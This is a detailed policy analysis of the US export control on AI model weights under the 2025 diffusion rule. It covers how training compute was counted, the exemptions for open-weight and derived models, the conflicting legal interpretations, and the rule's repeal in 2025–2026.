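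The first note defined model weights, which BIS also called parameters. The second counted the mathematical operations of pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those of collecting and curating the training data. The third covered *synthetic data*, meaning training data generated by a model. None of the notes mentioned reinforcement learning or inference compute, although the third did count some of the operations used by one model to generate training data for another.

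The exclusion for curation also covered the operations of models that filter training data. Developers now use models to judge the quality of their data and filter it, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by the research institute Epoch AI and staff of a Google DeepMind newsletter. If a model with 10^10 weights reads 10^14 word fragments of web text and discards the worst pages, it performs about 2 × 10^24 operations, none of which count. If it rewrites the pages instead, its output is synthetic data and the third note may apply.

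### Six operations per weight

BIS illustrated the count with a single layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs and so has N = I × O weights.

Training on one piece of data has two stages. In the forward pass, the model produces an output. For each weight, it multiplies an input by the weight and adds the result to a running total. That makes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to correct the weights, which takes two calculations of 2N operations each. One finds how the error depends on each weight. The other finds how it depends on each input, so that the program can go on to correct the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations, and the two passes together take 6N. For D pieces of data,

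training operations = 6 × N × D.

Training a network with only one layer doesn't require the last calculation, because there is no earlier layer to correct. BIS's formula therefore gives too high a count for its own example, but it works well for the deep networks the rule was meant to control. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count operations under the EU's AI Act, give the same formula for large language models. For these models, a piece of data is a *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

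Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 4 × 10^11 weights on 4 × 10^13 tokens. Pre-training takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below the threshold. The laboratory then spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, and the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26. The weights now fall under 4E091, although the file is no larger than before.

An extra 4.2 percent would have put this model over the threshold before any reinforcement learning, so small choices in the arithmetic matter. BIS wanted the count to cover all relevant layers, but the formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare each token with earlier tokens in the same text. With texts of several thousand tokens, these comparisons can add a few percent. BIS set no margin of error. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from an association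 of large AI companies, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. The European Commission allows an error of 30 percent in a developer's estimate and expects the developer to document its assumptions.

Developers also have to decide whether to count every operation their chips performed or only those the calculation required. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If our laboratory does this throughout the model, its chips perform about 8N operations per token, and pre-training takes 1.28 × 10^26 operations. Both the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission leave out the repeated work, which does not improve the model. BIS did not mention it, but told developers to count the required operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", which probably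 excludes the repeated work too.

### Models that use only some of their weights

BIS's example network uses all its weights for every piece of data, but many large models do not. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides some of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few experts for each token. The weights the model uses for any one token are its *active parameters*.

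Take a model with 10^12 weights, of which 5 × 10^10 are active. Training it on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

An exporter that followed BIS's example literally and used the total number of weights would get 2.4 × 10^26, twenty times as much, and would apply for a license it did not need. The smaller figure is correct because the second note covers the operations that training requires, and training requires no operations for an inactive expert.

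Two weight files of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A model that used all of its 10^12 weights for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, while the mixture-of-experts model would need 3.3 × 10^14 tokens.

### Fine-tuning by the developer and by others

BIS counted all fine-tuning operations and added them to those used in the model's earlier training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write that the 2023 executive order was unclear on whether fine-tuning counted. They worried that a developer would improve a model below the threshold through heavy fine-tuning instead of training a larger one from scratch. BIS's method prevents developers from avoiding the threshold this way.

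Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a milder rule, which would count fine-tuning only above 15 percent of the original training compute. They estimated that fine-tuning brought a statistically significant improvement, of about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent. Under their rule, our laboratory's reinforcement learning, at 10.4 percent of pre-training, would not have counted, and its model would have stayed below the threshold. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

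Heim and Koessler, who wanted to count only pre-training, considered it impractical to measure fine-tuning because developers and their customers repeat it many times on the same base model. Suppose our laboratory sends a model pre-trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations to a Brazilian AI company. This requires no license under 4E091. The company fine-tunes the model on controlled chips with another 5 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. It would now need a US license to send the fine-tuned model to its own branch in Tokyo, but it cannot know this unless the laboratory has told it how much compute the base model took. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, described the same problem in Europe, where developers must disclose their training compute to the authorities but not to the companies that modify their models.

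A laboratory could also have exploited this by exporting a base model just below the threshold and leaving the last stage of training to a foreign partner. As long as the partner kept the finished weights, nobody would have exported a controlled model. With 10,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, the partner could have added 10^25 operations in 29 days.

BIS restricted some arrangements of this kind through the conditions it set for companies with special permission to equip large data centers abroad. Without further authorization, these companies could not train a controlled model, even in part, outside the United States and its listed partners. They could fine-tune one there if the fine-tuning made up no more than 25 percent of the training operations.

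### Learning from another model

The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the operations used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute, and in some cases also counted those used to train the model that generated the data. Epoch AI noted that the executive order did not count synthetic data generation.

Here, the student is the model being trained, and the teacher is a model that generates data for it. An exporter first had to work out what share of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher. If the share was 10 percent or less, the exporter added nothing to the count for the synthetic data. If it was higher, the exporter added the operations the teacher had used to generate the data and, if the teacher's weights were also unpublished, all the operations used to train the teacher. Different versions of one model, such as fine-tuned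 variants or *checkpoints* (copies saved during training), counted as a single teacher.

Consider a small student with 8 × 10^9 weights. Training it on 10^13 tokens takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. Suppose a fifth of those tokens come from a teacher that has 5 × 10^11 weights and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At two operations per weight for each token, writing 2 × 10^12 tokens took the teacher 2 × 10^24 operations, about four times as many as training the student. The student's total depends on who can see the teacher's weights and its output:

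| Source of the synthetic data | Student's training | Writing the data | Teacher's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight teacher, 20 percent of training | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.02 × 10^26 |
| Open-weight teacher, 20 percent of training | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | not counted | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Closed-weight teacher, 9 percent of training | 4.8 × 10^23 | not counted | not counted | 4.8 × 10^23 |
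| Closed-weight teacher, 20 percent of training, data published | 4.8 × 10^23 | not counted | not counted | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Only the first student model crosses the threshold. BIS had good reason to count the teacher's training compute. If only the student's own training had counted, a laboratory could have distilled a controlled model into a small one and exported most of its abilities without a license. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent as much training compute, according to Epoch AI.

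But BIS's method treated a student model that had learned most of its teacher's abilities the same as one that had learned only a narrow skill, such as writing polite emails. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would not necessarily have covered the second student, because it also compared numbers of operations.

Under the 10 percent test, the student's count became about 420 times as large once the teacher's share of the training passed 10 percent. A developer could have avoided this by mixing in slightly more ordinary text, or by publishing the synthetic data, which everyone else could then have used to train a similar student.

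A student model could cross the threshold even if its teacher had not. If the teacher in the example had taken 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train, its weights would have been exempt. Adding the operations used to generate the data and train the student gives 1.015 × 10^26, so the smaller and presumably weaker model would have been controlled.

BIS was less clear about models trained on synthetic data from several other models. If multiple closed-weight models had generated the data for more than 10 percent of the training, the exporter had to add the training operations of only the one that had used the most. BIS did not say whether the 10 percent threshold applied to each of these models separately or to all of them combined. Two unrelated models that each generated the data for 6 percent of the training would have added to the count only if their shares were combined. If the threshold applied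 separately, a developer could have kept such operations out of the count by dividing the data generation among enough models.

BIS also ruled out counting the same training twice. Suppose model A, which took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, generates training data for models B and C, each of which takes another 10^25. B and C then generate data for model D, which takes 2.5 × 10^25. Leaving aside the operations used to generate the data, B and C each have a total of 7 × 10^25, and adding both to D's own training gives 1.65 × 10^26. Counting A only once reduces this to 1.05 × 10^26. If the exporter also counts only one of B and C, as it apparently should, D's total is 9.5 × 10^25 and D needs no license. BIS gave an example with the same structure but did not explain how the two provisions apply together.

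In another form of distillation, the teacher and student process the same existing text, and the student learns to match the scores the teacher gives to each possible next token. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. The third note probably covered the teacher's scores, because a model generated them. An exporter could still have argued that the training data was the text, which came from the web.

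The European Commission also counts the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, but it leaves out the teacher's training. Its method gives the first student in the table a total of 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about one-eightieth of the figure under the US rule.

### Reinforcement learning as training or as generated data

During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Generating these attempts is a step in training, but the attempts are also synthetic data. BIS did not say whether the second or the third note applied, and this could determine whether a model needed a license.

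The laboratory in the first example spent 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. Suppose its model, with 4 × 10^11 weights, wrote 8.75 × 10^12 tokens of attempts, and the laboratory trained it on one attempt in seven, or 1.25 × 10^12 tokens. Writing takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N, so the two parts are

writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (8.75 × 10^12) = 7 × 10^24 operations,

training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations.

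If writing the attempts is part of training, all of this counts, and the model is over the threshold with a total of 1.06 × 10^26 operations.

If the attempts are synthetic data, the model's own earlier checkpoints are the teacher model. Training on the attempts takes 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the total. This is below 10 percent, so the operations used to generate the attempts are not counted. The total is 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and the model needs no license.

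The difference largely disappears once training on the attempts exceeds 10 percent of the total, because the exporter then counts the operations used to generate them either way. The exporter does not count the model's earlier training again, because BIS ruled out double counting. Shares above 10 percent were already plausible in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

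Even above 10 percent, it is unclear whether the discarded attempts count. The third note covers the operations a teacher used to generate "the data", which might mean only the data the student trained on. In this example, generating the attempts the laboratory kept took 10^24 operations, and generating all of them took 7 × 10^24. The European Commission settled the same question for Europe by counting discarded data too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations used to generate all 100.

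Treating the attempts as part of training fits BIS's text better. The second note covers all steps of pre-training and later training and expressly includes forward passes, and reinforcement learning requires attempts. But BIS mentioned checkpoints in the third note, which suggests that it had considered models learning from their own earlier versions and meant to ignore this when the share was small. A cautious exporter would have used the higher figure.

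A developer may also use a separate model, called a *reward model*, to score the attempts. Running the reward model is arguably a step in the training, but BIS did not address whether the operations used to train it count. The Commission does not count them. Epoch AI considers this a serious gap in compute rules, because a model trained by reinforcement learning depends heavily on the quality of the scoring.

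### Could anyone check the figure?

A developer can easily count its own pre-training operations because it knows how many weights are active and how many tokens it used. A government official with only the weights file could count the weights but could not tell how many tokens the developer trained them on.

Officials could have checked a developer's figure against an estimate based on its chip use, a method the Commission accepts as an alternative to the 6ND formula. The estimate depends on what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. That share is especially uncertain for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which they do less efficiently than training. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning.

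Suppose records show that the laboratory used 10,000 chips for 60 days of reinforcement learning, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 5.2 × 10^25 operations. At 5 to 20 percent of full speed, they would have performed between 2.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Adding the 9.6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training gives a total between 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26, so we could not tell from the records whether the model crossed the 10^26 threshold.

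*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing the two methods as one way to verify a training run, along with monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. A comparison would expose a developer that declared 4 × 10^25 operations after using enough chips for 3 × 10^26, but it would be of little use for a model close to the threshold.

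Synthetic data is harder to check, because the model that generated it may have run on another company's chips. An exporter may not know that a contractor used a closed-weight model to write the data it sold. Even if the exporter knows which model was used, it may not know how much compute went into training it. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from synthetic data, some of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The rule would not have controlled phi-4's weights, because Microsoft published them. But a company that built a closed-weight model in the same way would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o to complete its count, and OpenAI would not have been obliged to provide that figure.

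The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the synthetic parts of a training set. Developers rarely use everything they generate, and they mix what they keep with other data. This is a stronger objection to the European method than to the American one. Under the rule, once a large closed-weight teacher's share passed 10 percent, training the teacher had usually taken far more compute than generating the data, so a rough estimate of the compute for generation was enough.

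An exporter mainly needed to know which model was the teacher, how much compute had gone into it, and whether its share exceeded 10 percent. A developer that logs the source of its data can determine the first and third. BIS would have had to rely on the developer's account for much of this, since officials could not reliably identify a teacher from the student's weights.

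## How the rule exempted open-weight models and weaker closed models

The rule exempted a model trained with 10^26 or more operations if its developer had published the weights, if someone had made it from a published model with a limited amount of further training, or if it was a closed model that counted as weaker than the best published one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out these exemptions in Notes 1 and 2 to ECCN 4E091, which are separate from the technical notes on counting operations. Note 1 is mostly easy to apply, but Note 2 depends on how many operations it would take to train a hypothetical model, and law firms interpreted it in incompatible ways.

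### Published weights

BIS exempted published weights under the general exclusion for published material. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open developers had used less compute, and closed developers had found better training methods and kept them private.

BIS saw open publication as beneficial mainly because it let many more people put a model to good use. Only the developer, companies that negotiated with it, and anyone who stole the weights could use a closed model's weights. Small research groups could use open weights to study the safety of models and develop defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could use them to build products that need expertise the leading developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation software, where small firms had built many of the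 best applications using open-weight models.

BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks for the open models that existed in January 2025, all of which were below the threshold as far as it knew. But the exemption had no upper limit on training compute. It would have covered an open model trained with 10^27 operations, and BIS would have had to amend the regulations to control such a model.

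Some models that people call open would not have qualified. The law firm WilmerHale warned in a client alert, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), that the exemption depended on a model's license, the developer's conditions for using it. If a developer lets anyone download its weights but forbids them to share copies, the weights are probably not "published" in the legal sense. A ban on certain uses, such as surveillance, is less clearly a problem because it does not stop people from sharing the weights.

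### Closed models made from published ones

Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and keep the result private. BIS did not want to restrict this work, so in Note 1 it also exempted closed models derived from published ones, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. Without the limit, a developer could have started from a small published model, done nearly all of the training in private, and exported the result freely.

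The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the *Note 2 number*, whichever was higher. The Note 2 number is our term for the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. The fixed figure applied unless the Note 2 number exceeded 10^26. If the Note 2 number rose to 4 × 10^26, for example, the limit would rise to 10^26.

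Suppose the Note 2 number is below 10^26, as it presumably was in January 2025. One company takes a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25. Another takes a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 and adds 3 × 10^25. Both finished models total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. The first company can export its model without a license under 4E091 because its additional training is within the limit, but the second company's model is controlled because its additional training exceeds the limit.

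With additional training limited to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the exemption made a difference only if the published model had itself taken more than 7.5 × 10^25. Otherwise, the total would stay below the 10^26 threshold anyway. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models of early 2025, so probably no published model was yet large enough for the exemption to matter.

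BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 operations in its introduction to the rule and as 2.5 × 10^25 in the binding regulation. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt under the regulation but not under the introduction. WilmerHale told its clients that the limit was 10^25 operations or 10 percent, which matches neither BIS figure. A client relying on that advice would have applied for a license it did not need for the first company's model.

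Law firms also disagreed about what the 25 percent was a percentage of. BIS's wording was "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". ArentFox Schiff took this to mean the operations used to train the best open-weight model, while Perkins Coie took it to mean the derived model's own total. Perkins Coie's reading is possible because BIS defined "operations" in *Technical* Note 2. But Note 1 and Note 2 appear together under their own heading, so BIS more likely meant the number in Note 2.

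The limit could differ greatly depending on which number it is a share of. Suppose a published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, but more efficient published methods could match it with 10^26. A company then trains the model further, using another 6 × 10^25 operations. If the limit is a share of the derived model's total, it is 1.15 × 10^26 operations, and the company is well within it. If the limit is a share of the Note 2 number, it is 2.5 × 10^25, and the company needs a license.

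Synthetic data complicates the count. A company might fine-tune the published 9 × 10^25 model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, entirely on unpublished answers from a closed-weight teacher that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The fine-tuning makes up 14 percent of the total, which is above the 10 percent threshold at which BIS's method for synthetic data adds the teacher's training to the count. If the teacher's operations also count as *additional* training, the additional training totals about 2.15 × 10^26 operations and the company loses the exemption. BIS did not address this case, but it used the same defined term for both counts, and it would have had good reason to control a model that had acquired the abilities of a controlled one.

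### Closed models behind the best open one

In the rule's introduction, BIS described the remaining exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. The exemption was meant to spare developers a pointless burden, since no one would have reason to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download.

In Note 2, however, BIS turned this into a comparison of operations. An exporter first has to identify the most advanced published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and then find the Note 2 number for that model. The closed model is exempt if it took fewer operations to train than that number, so the exporter never has to test it.

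When the best open model takes a great deal of compute to match, the exemption works roughly as BIS described. If the Note 2 threshold is 4 × 10^26 operations, a developer needs no license to export a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26.

On this reading, however, a strong open model that takes little compute to train does not exempt weaker closed models from control. If the best published methods can match the strongest open model with 5 × 10^24 operations, the exemption covers only closed models trained with less than that, which the threshold left uncontrolled anyway. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations stays under control, even if it does worse than the open model on every benchmark. There would be little reason to steal such a model, but its developer would still need a license to send it to a Brazilian bank.

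The exemption could also be too generous. If the Note 2 number is 4 × 10^26 and a laboratory's secret methods are three times as efficient as the best published ones, its model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^26 by published methods. It would be far more capable than the best open model but still exempt. BIS could have foreseen this, since it had attributed closed models' lead partly to such secret methods.

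The Note 2 number can also differ from the compute used to train the open model. It is lower if the developer trained the model wastefully, and it can be higher if the developer published the weights but not the training method. For example, if a developer trained an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations, using an unpublished method twice as efficient as any published one, the model's Note 2 number would be 1.6 × 10^26.

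BIS added that the Note 2 number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it. Suppose the number is 2 × 10^26 and a laboratory has been exporting a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Researchers then publish a method that matches the open model on which the number is based, using 5 × 10^25 operations. Without BIS's addition, the laboratory would now need a license to export the same model.

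The result is less clear if a better open model appears and the new method can match it with 8 × 10^25 operations. An exporter could argue that the number stays at 2 × 10^26, and BIS's aim of providing certainty supports this, but a fresh calculation would give 8 × 10^25. Either way, BIS's addition protects a high number only after someone has established it. If the first official calculation had come after the efficient method was published, the number would have started at 5 × 10^25.

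### How lawyers read Note 2

Perkins Coie read Note 2 as described above, as referring to the minimum number of operations needed to train a model that performs as well as the best open one. ArentFox Schiff seems to have meant the number of operations actually used to train the open model, which would let the scale "float upwards" as developers published larger models. WilmerHale also wrote that the number of operations determines whether one model is more powerful than another, but did not address whether this meant the minimum or the actual number.

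*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, followed BIS's introduction to the rule. It described closed models less powerful than the most advanced open model as exempt from control, even above the 10^26 threshold, and did not mention comparing models by training operations.

To compare the three readings, assume that the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but that the most efficient published methods could match it with 5 × 10^25:

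| Closed model | Minimum operations to match the open model (Perkins Coie) | Operations the open model took (ArentFox Schiff) | Capability (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the open model | License needed | Exempt | Exempt |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, stronger than the open model | License needed | Exempt | License needed |
| 2.5 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the open model | License needed | License needed | Exempt |

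Perkins Coie's reading fits the regulation best. BIS referred expressly to the most efficient published methods, and those words would have no purpose if only the open model's actual training compute counted. An exporter with a weak model trained with a lot of compute would surely have relied on the capability reading, which best fits the reasoning BIS gave in the rule's introduction. But an introduction can only help to interpret the regulation, and here the regulation is specific.

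BIS did not explain why it compared models by training operations. As with the threshold itself, it may have wanted a figure that developers knew in advance and could not manipulate by making their models do badly on a test.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that the thresholds would rise automatically as open-weight models advanced. Perkins Coie read the rule to mean that they would rise only after the Note 2 number had passed 10^26. Open models could improve for years without raising that number far enough if training methods improved as quickly as the models did.

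### Benchmarks, reasoning time and who was to decide

BIS did not list the "widely used benchmarks" or explain how to combine them. The choice of benchmarks and weights could determine which open model was the most advanced. Suppose open model X scores 80 on mathematics and 50 on programming, while open model Y scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, X leads by 65 to 63. If programming counts double, Y leads by 64 to 60. Suppose also that matching X takes 2 × 10^26 training operations and matching Y takes 9 × 10^25. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt under equal weights but controlled if programming counts double.

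The rankings of real models also vary by index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights. Lawfare reported that the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a leaderboard for programming websites. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful proprietary ones.

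General benchmarks also don't measure the dangers BIS had in mind. An open model might be excellent at mathematics but know little about viruses. A closed model trained largely on biological data would be exempt if its training used fewer operations than the Note 2 number. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would then have a good reason to steal it, contrary to the reasoning behind the exemption.

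BIS also did not specify how much inference compute to allow during the tests. For example, the best open model might score 50 percent when it answers at once and 70 percent when it reasons for a long time. A model that answers at once might need 6 × 10^25 training operations to score 50 percent and 2.4 × 10^26 to score 70 percent. If the exporter lets the hypothetical model reason for as long as the open model, it might reach 70 percent with little more than 6 × 10^25. The Note 2 number could therefore be well below the threshold or more than twice the threshold, depending on the test conditions.

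Even with these choices settled, someone would have to estimate the training compute of a model that does not exist. Scaling laws would help, but they predict a model's loss much better than its benchmark scores. Two competent laboratories could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of two.

In the rule's introduction, BIS assigned the comparison between closed and open models to the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that evaluated advanced models. Exporters could classify their own models, relying on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS for a ruling. The law firm ArentFox Schiff recommended asking BIS to anyone who found it difficult to compare a closed model with an open one.

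BIS's wording, taken literally, did not let exporters classify their own models without such guidance or opinions, so until some appeared they would have had to ask for a ruling. Neither the institute nor the Energy Department appears to have issued an opinion before the Commerce Department dropped enforcement in May 2025. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page answering common questions, covered chip quotas, data centers and deadlines but did not explain the exemptions for model weights. This is weak evidence that no guidance existed, since it could have appeared elsewhere. There was also little urgency to issue any, since the Carnegie Endowment and WilmerHale both reported that no existing model met the conditions for control.

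An opinion would also have needed frequent updates, because the Note 2 number might have risen each time a developer published a stronger open model. Owners of closed models just above the old number would then have had to wait for a new opinion or ask BIS individually.

### Publishing as a way out of the control

An American laboratory would have needed a license to give a controlled model's weights to a Brazilian bank, but it could have posted the same weights on a public website without one. Anyone, including the bank and the Chinese military, could then have downloaded them.

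*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the exemption for open weights an "escape hatch" and was most concerned about its effect abroad. For example, an Indian company that trained a model above the threshold on chips covered by US law would need an American license to share the closed weights with a customer in Indonesia, but could publish them without one. CSIS thought this would encourage countries outside the group of close partners to invest in open-source AI, as part of a gradual move away from American control.

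BIS did not directly discuss developers who might publish their weights to avoid the control, so its answer has to be inferred from its reasons for the exemption. It said that openness brought large benefits, that open models were behind closed ones, and that the government would monitor the risks and consider a response if they grew. BIS also described the weights of advanced models as valuable property that developers guard closely. A company that publishes its weights gives competitors free use of a model it spent heavily to train. Few commercial laboratories would do that just to serve a foreign customer, such as a bank in Brazil, especially when they could sell that customer API access without a license.

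This answer is reasonable for companies that make their money by selling access to their models. It is weaker for a government-backed laboratory that cares more about influence than revenue, or for a company that earns its money elsewhere and might have published anyway. It also fits poorly with BIS's fear of even one diverted copy, since publication lets anyone get a copy. BIS's position therefore depended heavily on open models remaining less capable than closed ones, and the gap between them has varied since.

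A developer could also have published a base model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, then applied another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and kept the resulting model private. That model would be a closed model derived from a published one, and the additional training would be within the limit, so the developer could export it without a license under 4E091. If most of the model's skill at breaking into computers came from the reinforcement learning, the exported file would contain the capability BIS wanted to protect. Others could try to repeat the training on the public base model, but at the speeds assumed earlier this would occupy 10,000 chips for 58 days, and they might not know the method.

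Publishing the base model could also have exempted other companies' closed models. If no published method could match the base model with fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations, the Note 2 number would have risen to at least that figure, and every closed model trained with less would have become exempt.

BIS could have closed the loophole for open-weight models only by controlling publication itself, which would have harmed the research and small businesses it wanted to protect. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* was written when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. It called a ban on open models a terrible idea but argued that developers should have to reduce their models' risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Such a requirement would apply before release, while the developer still has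 the only copy.

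## From publication to repeal, January 2025 to November 2026

Companies and foreign governments that opposed the diffusion rule objected mainly to its limits on chips. The control on model weights drew less attention, partly because no model met its conditions when the rule appeared. The Commerce Department abandoned both in May 2025. The weight control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the department removed it in November 2026 without an equivalent replacement.

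### Chip quotas and their opponents

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sorted countries into three tiers for the sale of advanced chips. The first tier, made up of 18 US partners, faced few restrictions. The third tier included China and the other embargoed countries, for which officials would presume denial of license applications, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) counted more than 120 countries in the second tier. BIS gave each of them a quota of chips.

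Small orders did not count toward the quota. A buyer in a second-tier country could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a license. A separate rule limited the share of their computing power that American cloud companies could install outside the first tier.

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rule's quotas directly limited chip makers' sales, and its ceiling on foreign data centers limited where cloud companies could expand. Governments objected to their status as well as to the limits on supply, since the second tier included close US partners such as Israel and EU members such as Poland. Gayed wrote that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with chip suppliers outside the United States.

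Supporters doubted that these buyers could turn to other suppliers. The AI developer Anthropic calculated in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's best. It also argued that only a worldwide license requirement would stop Chinese companies from buying chips through shell companies in third countries, and cited a $390 million prosecution in Singapore. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 reasoning model days after the rule, had named the embargo on advanced chips as its main constraint.

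Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule in force while it considered changes, arguing that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May 15 compliance date. Some of its evidence was indirect, such as the $16 billion worth of Nvidia H20 chips that Chinese companies had ordered before the government restricted the chip in April 2025. Anthropic also stood to benefit, because American laboratories were short of chips, as its letter noted, and limits on sales abroad would have left more for buyers at home.

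### What commenters said about weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 67 public comments on the rule by the end of the comment period on May 16, 2025. Four comments that dealt with model weights or the compute threshold came from Anthropic, two research organizations and a university professor. They included both support for the weight control and criticism of how BIS had defined it, but four comments are too few to show what most commenters thought.

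Anthropic briefly supported the control, recommending "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Its detailed proposals included letting second-tier countries earn larger quotas through agreements against smuggling, lowering the 1,700-chip limit on orders without a license, and increasing funding for enforcement, but none concerned weights. It based its case for chip controls on scaling laws, but did not discuss whether 10^26 operations was the right threshold for models.

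The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a fuller case for protecting weights. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* described the theft of weights as a "compute shortcut" for adversaries, which was similar to BIS's reasoning when it controlled weights alongside chips. IAPS recommended that the next rule secure important models stored abroad. This aim is narrower than licensing exports of weights, which lets officials refuse a particular recipient, but security requirements also protect a developer's own copies in its foreign data centers.

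Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the rule's compute threshold. In a comment that he also posted online, he called the regulation "misguided", particularly for models trained with 10^26 operations. He told his online readers that he had no idea whether such comments had any effect.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, supported the rule but doubted that its definitions would last. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) raised the problem of algorithmic progress and the difference between pre-training and other uses of compute. It also proposed changing how BIS defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. A revised rule could have addressed these weaknesses in the model controls, but MIRI published its response on May 14, a day after Commerce had announced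 on its website that it was abandoning the whole rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also backed controls on both chips and weights. Its president, Brad Carson, argued for playing "hardball" with adversaries, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. The group saw weights and chips as parts of the AI supply chain that foreign militaries wanted. After the repeal, Gayed took the opposite view and called the weight control an example of central planning. Neither position depended on the 10^26 threshold, since both arguments would apply whatever measure a government used to select models.

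### Why Commerce dropped the rule

In its announcement of May 12–13, 2025, Commerce argued mainly that the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries in the second tier. The law firm O'Melveny reported that the diplomatic concerns extended to the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Commerce also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a much simpler one.

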